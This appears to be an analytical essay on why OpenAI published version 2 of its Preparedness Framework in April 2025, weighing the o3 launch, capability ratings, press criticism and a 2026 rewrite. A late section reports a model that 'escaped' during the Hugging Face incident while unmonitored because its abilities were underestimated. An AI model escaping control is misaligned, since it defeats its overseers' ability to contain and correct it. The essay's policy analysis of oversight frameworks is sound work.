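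The system card for o3 and o4-mini is better evidence. In it, OpenAI described the release as the first launch and system card under version 2, and reported the SAG's conclusions using the new Tracked Categories and High threshold. Reviewing all the results and writing them up could hardly have taken the SAG and OpenAI only one day. OpenAI was therefore probably applying version 2 internally before publishing it, though it has not said when the SAG reviewed o3 or when the leadership approved the new framework.

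If the inference is right, OpenAI had a practical reason to publish version 2 by 16 April, because outsiders could not have made sense of a system card that judged o3 against an unpublished policy. OpenAI could have written the card under the beta framework instead, but it would then have had to rate o3 for persuasion and use the low and medium levels it was about to abolish.

The reorganization would also have made the beta awkward to use, because by mid-April other groups were doing the work the beta assigned to a Preparedness team.

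OpenAI had not delayed earlier launches for the rewrite. It released GPT-4.5 under the beta framework on 27 February, almost three weeks after announcing that it was revising the framework. It published no system card for GPT-4.1, so o3 and o4-mini were the first launch after GPT-4.5 for which it meant to publish a Preparedness assessment. These facts fit the explanation that the new text was ready, or nearly ready, by mid-April and the launch determined the exact publication date.

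### Whether the beta would have stopped o3

A less flattering explanation is that OpenAI changed its rules because o3 would have broken them. Fortune (2025) reported on the day of the launch that OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium risk", so a reader could easily suspect that o3 exceeded that level.

OpenAI had already released a version of o3 under the beta framework. It had rated deep research, which runs on an early o3, medium in all four areas, and the beta allowed deployment at those ratings. Subscribers had been using deep research for ten weeks when o3 came out.

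The finished o3 was more capable than the early version, so the ratings for deep research don't settle the question. OpenAI never published ratings of o3 under the beta, but it is possible to compare the published evidence with the beta's definitions of high:

| Area of the beta | What high required | Evidence about the finished o3 | Probable rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Finding and exploiting valuable flaws in well-defended targets alone, or carrying out a detailed attack plan alone | Failed both simulated attacks, even with a rough plan | Medium |
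| CBRN | Helping anyone with basic training create a threat, or an expert develop a new one | Below High on help for novices; OpenAI gave no rating on new threats | Medium |
| Model autonomy | Open-ended, novel machine-learning work in a company's real code | Reproduced 44% of employees' code changes, but did poorly on open-ended research | Medium, but closest to the line |
| Persuasion | Matching a "country-wide change agent" | None published | Unknown, probably medium |

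These ratings are inferences. The cybersecurity rating is fairly reliable, because the beta's definition is close to what the simulated attacks tested. The doubt about the CBRN rating concerns the expert clause that OpenAI dropped from version 2. But even ChatGPT agent, three months later, gave experts little help with new threats, and o3 is unlikely to have helped them more.

Autonomy is harder to judge because o3 doesn't clearly fit either the medium or the high level in the beta. The high level required open-ended tasks that would be a significant step towards self-improvement, such as a pull request at OpenAI that trains a new model to get better at editing code. o3 could reproduce nearly half of a sample of OpenAI's pull requests, but many code changes are routine, so this may not meet that standard. The medium level described well-specified tasks in toy or standalone code, while o3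 was reproducing changes that OpenAI's staff had made. The SAG would have had to use its judgement, and medium seems the more natural reading.

OpenAI has published no persuasion results for o3 to compare. The finished o3 would have had to rise a whole level above deep research in about two months, which is possible but would be surprising. OpenAI could have tested o3 for persuasion privately before deciding to drop the category, but there is no public sign that it did.

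Even a high score would not necessarily have stopped the launch, because the beta's limit applied to the model with its protections in place. For persuasion, OpenAI could have trained o3 to refuse more political requests and run the tests again. It would also have had to strengthen its security against theft. This extra work might have delayed the launch.

The autonomy score would have been much harder to lower this way. In the beta's sample scorecard, the protected model scores low for autonomy because it can no longer chain actions together. OpenAI could not have done that to o3, whose main attraction was combining web searches, code and image analysis to solve problems. If a coding agent had scored high, the beta might have forced OpenAI to choose between releasing a useful product and following the rule, although OpenAI had suggested in the beta that restricting a model to trusted users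 might count as a protection.

Version 2 makes this conflict less likely. For a model rated High in self-improvement, the table of thresholds requires only strong security controls. For biology and cybersecurity, it also requires safeguards against misuse before release. OpenAI still has to judge that the overall risk is small enough, but it no longer has to make the released model less capable of research or keep it from the public.

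The rewrite therefore removed an obstacle for some future model, but probably not for o3. OpenAI was still ruling out a High rating in self-improvement in February 2026, so the obstacle was not close. OpenAI has not said that this obstacle influenced the rewrite, and removing it would not explain why version 2 had to come out before o3.

### Models expected to reach High

OpenAI's first reason for the rewrite, that more dangerous models were coming, was a good reason to have new rules in 2025. Under the beta framework, the company would have had to clear ChatGPT agent, the first model it treated as High, using a method it had come to consider flawed.

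However, version 2 would have served this purpose if OpenAI had published it on almost any of the 142 days between the February warning about biology and the launch of ChatGPT agent in July.

This explanation also fits best with what OpenAI had said in February. A company needs to refine its thresholds and mitigation strategies when it expects to rely on its protections. OpenAI didn't give that reason in the February document, however. It cited only what it had learned from testing, experts and research, which corresponds to the fourth reason in section 1.1, about experience. It didn't mention faster releases or the growing number of laboratories, but the document has only a few sentences about the revision, so the omission doesn't show that OpenAI thought of those reasons later.

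### Bad press

OpenAI had several reasons to want good news about safety in mid-April. The Financial Times story was four days old, GPT-4.1 had come out without a system card, and a journalist was asking why the head of Preparedness had left. OpenAI used the new framework to answer critics when its spokesperson referred Obsolete to it.

The February statement rules out the simplest version of this explanation, that the criticism caused the rewrite, because it shows that OpenAI was already working on a revision two months before the Financial Times story. Version 2 is also 21 pages long, with 12 entries in its change log and detailed appendices on safeguards, so nobody could have written it in the few hours after a journalist's email.

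The criticism might still have affected the date. OpenAI could have already finished the document and released it early to give reporters something else to write about. Obsolete reports that the framework appeared shortly after the request for comment, which fits this explanation. But if OpenAI needed to publish version 2 before it launched o3 the next morning, the request could have brought publication forward by a day at most. The order of events on 15 April doesn't show whether the request made any difference.

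The framework's content makes it a poor answer to the complaints. In version 2, OpenAI neither set a minimum testing time nor promised a system card for every model. It also removed persuasion as a risk category and weakened the promise to test fine-tuned models, which led to more critical coverage within a day. A company trying mainly to improve its reputation that week could have postponed those changes, or at least explained them better.

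Candela's announcement may also have been connected with the framework. He had waited three weeks to make his move public, and did so the day before OpenAI published the framework, which he had helped prepare. He may have been waiting until the work was nearly out, but this is a guess, as he didn't give that reason.

### An outside timetable

Governments were also asking AI companies for documents like the Preparedness Framework. In the spring of 2025, the European Union was drafting a code of practice for general-purpose AI models, and companies that expected to sign it had a reason to make their policies consistent with it.

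OpenAI does not seem to have designed version 2 to satisfy the European code. Version 2 dropped persuasion, whereas the document that OpenAI published in May 2026 to meet the code covers harmful manipulation. OpenAI also wrote that document separately rather than submitting the Preparedness Framework itself.

Version 2 lists "relevant legal and policy mandates" as one of several things OpenAI considers when it assesses risks. The reasons given in Section 1.1 for the update include no law or deadline.

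The Paris summit is a better example of an outside date that mattered to OpenAI, because the company prepared a report on its safety commitments for it. Meta adopted its own framework a week before the summit. OpenAI had only announced by then that a revision was coming, and published it two months later. If OpenAI was working to a diplomatic deadline, the summit was the obvious one, and the revision came too late for it. OpenAI may have had a less visible deadline, such as one promised to a regulator or a customer, but there is no public evidence of one.

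### The next rewrite, in 2026

OpenAI's behaviour in 2026 is a second case to compare. In section 4.4 of version 2, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached the Critical threshold. In an appendix, it also promised to review the framework at least once a year.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capability in Astra. Eleven days later, in its post on pacing model development, it wrote that it would "evolve" the framework. It evidently had not published a new version when it rated Astra Critical two weeks after that, on 1 September. The conditions it applied to Astra match version 2, and the words "Preparedness Framework" in the announcement of the rating link to the April 2025 blog post.

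There is no sign of a new version since then either:

- On 28 September, in OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, the company wrote that developers should have to document their safety case before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It was "working on a framework to codify these practices", but did not say whether this would replace the Preparedness Framework or stand beside it.
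- Between 7 October and 9 November, the entries on OpenAI's *Safety* news page included an updated Model Spec and several reports on new models, but no new Preparedness Framework.
- On 18 November, the company described its protections from research to release in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, without announcing a new version in its summary.

OpenAI therefore appears to have released its first Critical model under rules it had expected to update before the release, and to have still been using them in early December. In 2025, it published version 2 within 67 days of saying that a revision was under way, whereas by 5 December 2026, 109 days had passed without a replacement.

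OpenAI set new requirements for isolation, monitoring and alignment before it restarted its largest training run. But outsiders have to piece the new standard together from blog posts, and OpenAI can change rules published there without the Safety Advisory Group review it promised for changes to the framework.

OpenAI also justified this revision differently. In 2025, it wrote mostly about what it expected to happen, such as models soon becoming dangerous. In August 2026, it pointed to two things that had already happened, the Hugging Face incident and the first evidence about Astra, and to rapid progress in its research. It wanted an approach that went beyond the existing framework and covered training as well as deployment.

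Press accounts put this more strongly than the post itself, which doesn't admit that the framework had failed. Axios reported that OpenAI was already rewriting the document. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company said the framework no longer fits the systems it is building.

Still, the incident exposes a weakness in making testing during development depend on OpenAI's forecasts, as version 2 does. Constantin reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company had not been monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated the model's abilities. Version 2's rule gives no protection when the forecast is too low, whereas the beta promised testing throughout training regardless of forecasts. More testing would not by itself have contained the model, but it might have corrected the underestimate.

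### The disputed end of the Preparedness team

A report about staffing also preceded this rewrite. On 17 August 2026, the day before OpenAI announced the revision, Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, summarized a Financial Times report that the company had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July, a few weeks after the Hugging Face incident. Senior staff in existing teams had taken over subjects such as biology and cybersecurity, and nobody appeared to have lost a job. OpenAI described the change as streamlining before it sold shares to the public.

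OpenAI denied it the next day. A spokesperson told Constantin, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and said that the research leaders for all three Tracked Categories reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report.

Both sides describe separate leaders for separate risks, and they disagree mainly over whether that arrangement still counts as a team. OpenAI's spokesperson had described much the same arrangement to Obsolete in April 2025, when the work was already spread over several groups. Either OpenAI brought the team back together after that, or the change in July 2026 was smaller than the word "disbanded" suggests.

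In both years, OpenAI reorganized its preparedness staff within weeks of rewriting the framework or announcing a rewrite. This timing is weak evidence that the company dismantles the team and then loosens the rules, because the 2025 revision was under way before Candela left, and he had worked on it. Nobody knows yet whether the 2026 rules will be looser, and the safeguards OpenAI described in August are stricter than before. Constantin's worry that no single team now has the whole picture is more reasonable. Under version 2, the SAG is supposed to have that picture, but it reviews evidence that other people collect.

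### What 2026 suggests about April 2025

The release of Astra shows that OpenAI does not wait for a new framework before launching an important model. It could probably have launched o3 under the beta too, as it had deep research and GPT-4.5. The o3 launch was therefore more plausibly a convenient deadline for a revision that was already almost ready.

The comparison also suggests that expecting a dangerous model is not enough to get new rules published. OpenAI had said in writing that it expected to update the framework before a model reached Critical, but it did not do so in time. It had made no such statement about High, yet it published version 2 three months before a model reached that level. One difference is that OpenAI had more warning before High. It knew in February 2025 that its models were approaching High in biology, whereas less than four weeks passed between its first public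 warning about Astra and the Critical rating.

The best-supported account of the April date combines two of the explanations. By early February at the latest, OpenAI had decided to revise the framework, probably in part because it expected to need better rules for High models. The launch of o3 then determined the day, though the evidence for this is circumstantial. A dated record of the SAG's review of o3, or of the leadership's approval of version 2, would show whether OpenAI settled on the new rules before or after it saw o3's results.
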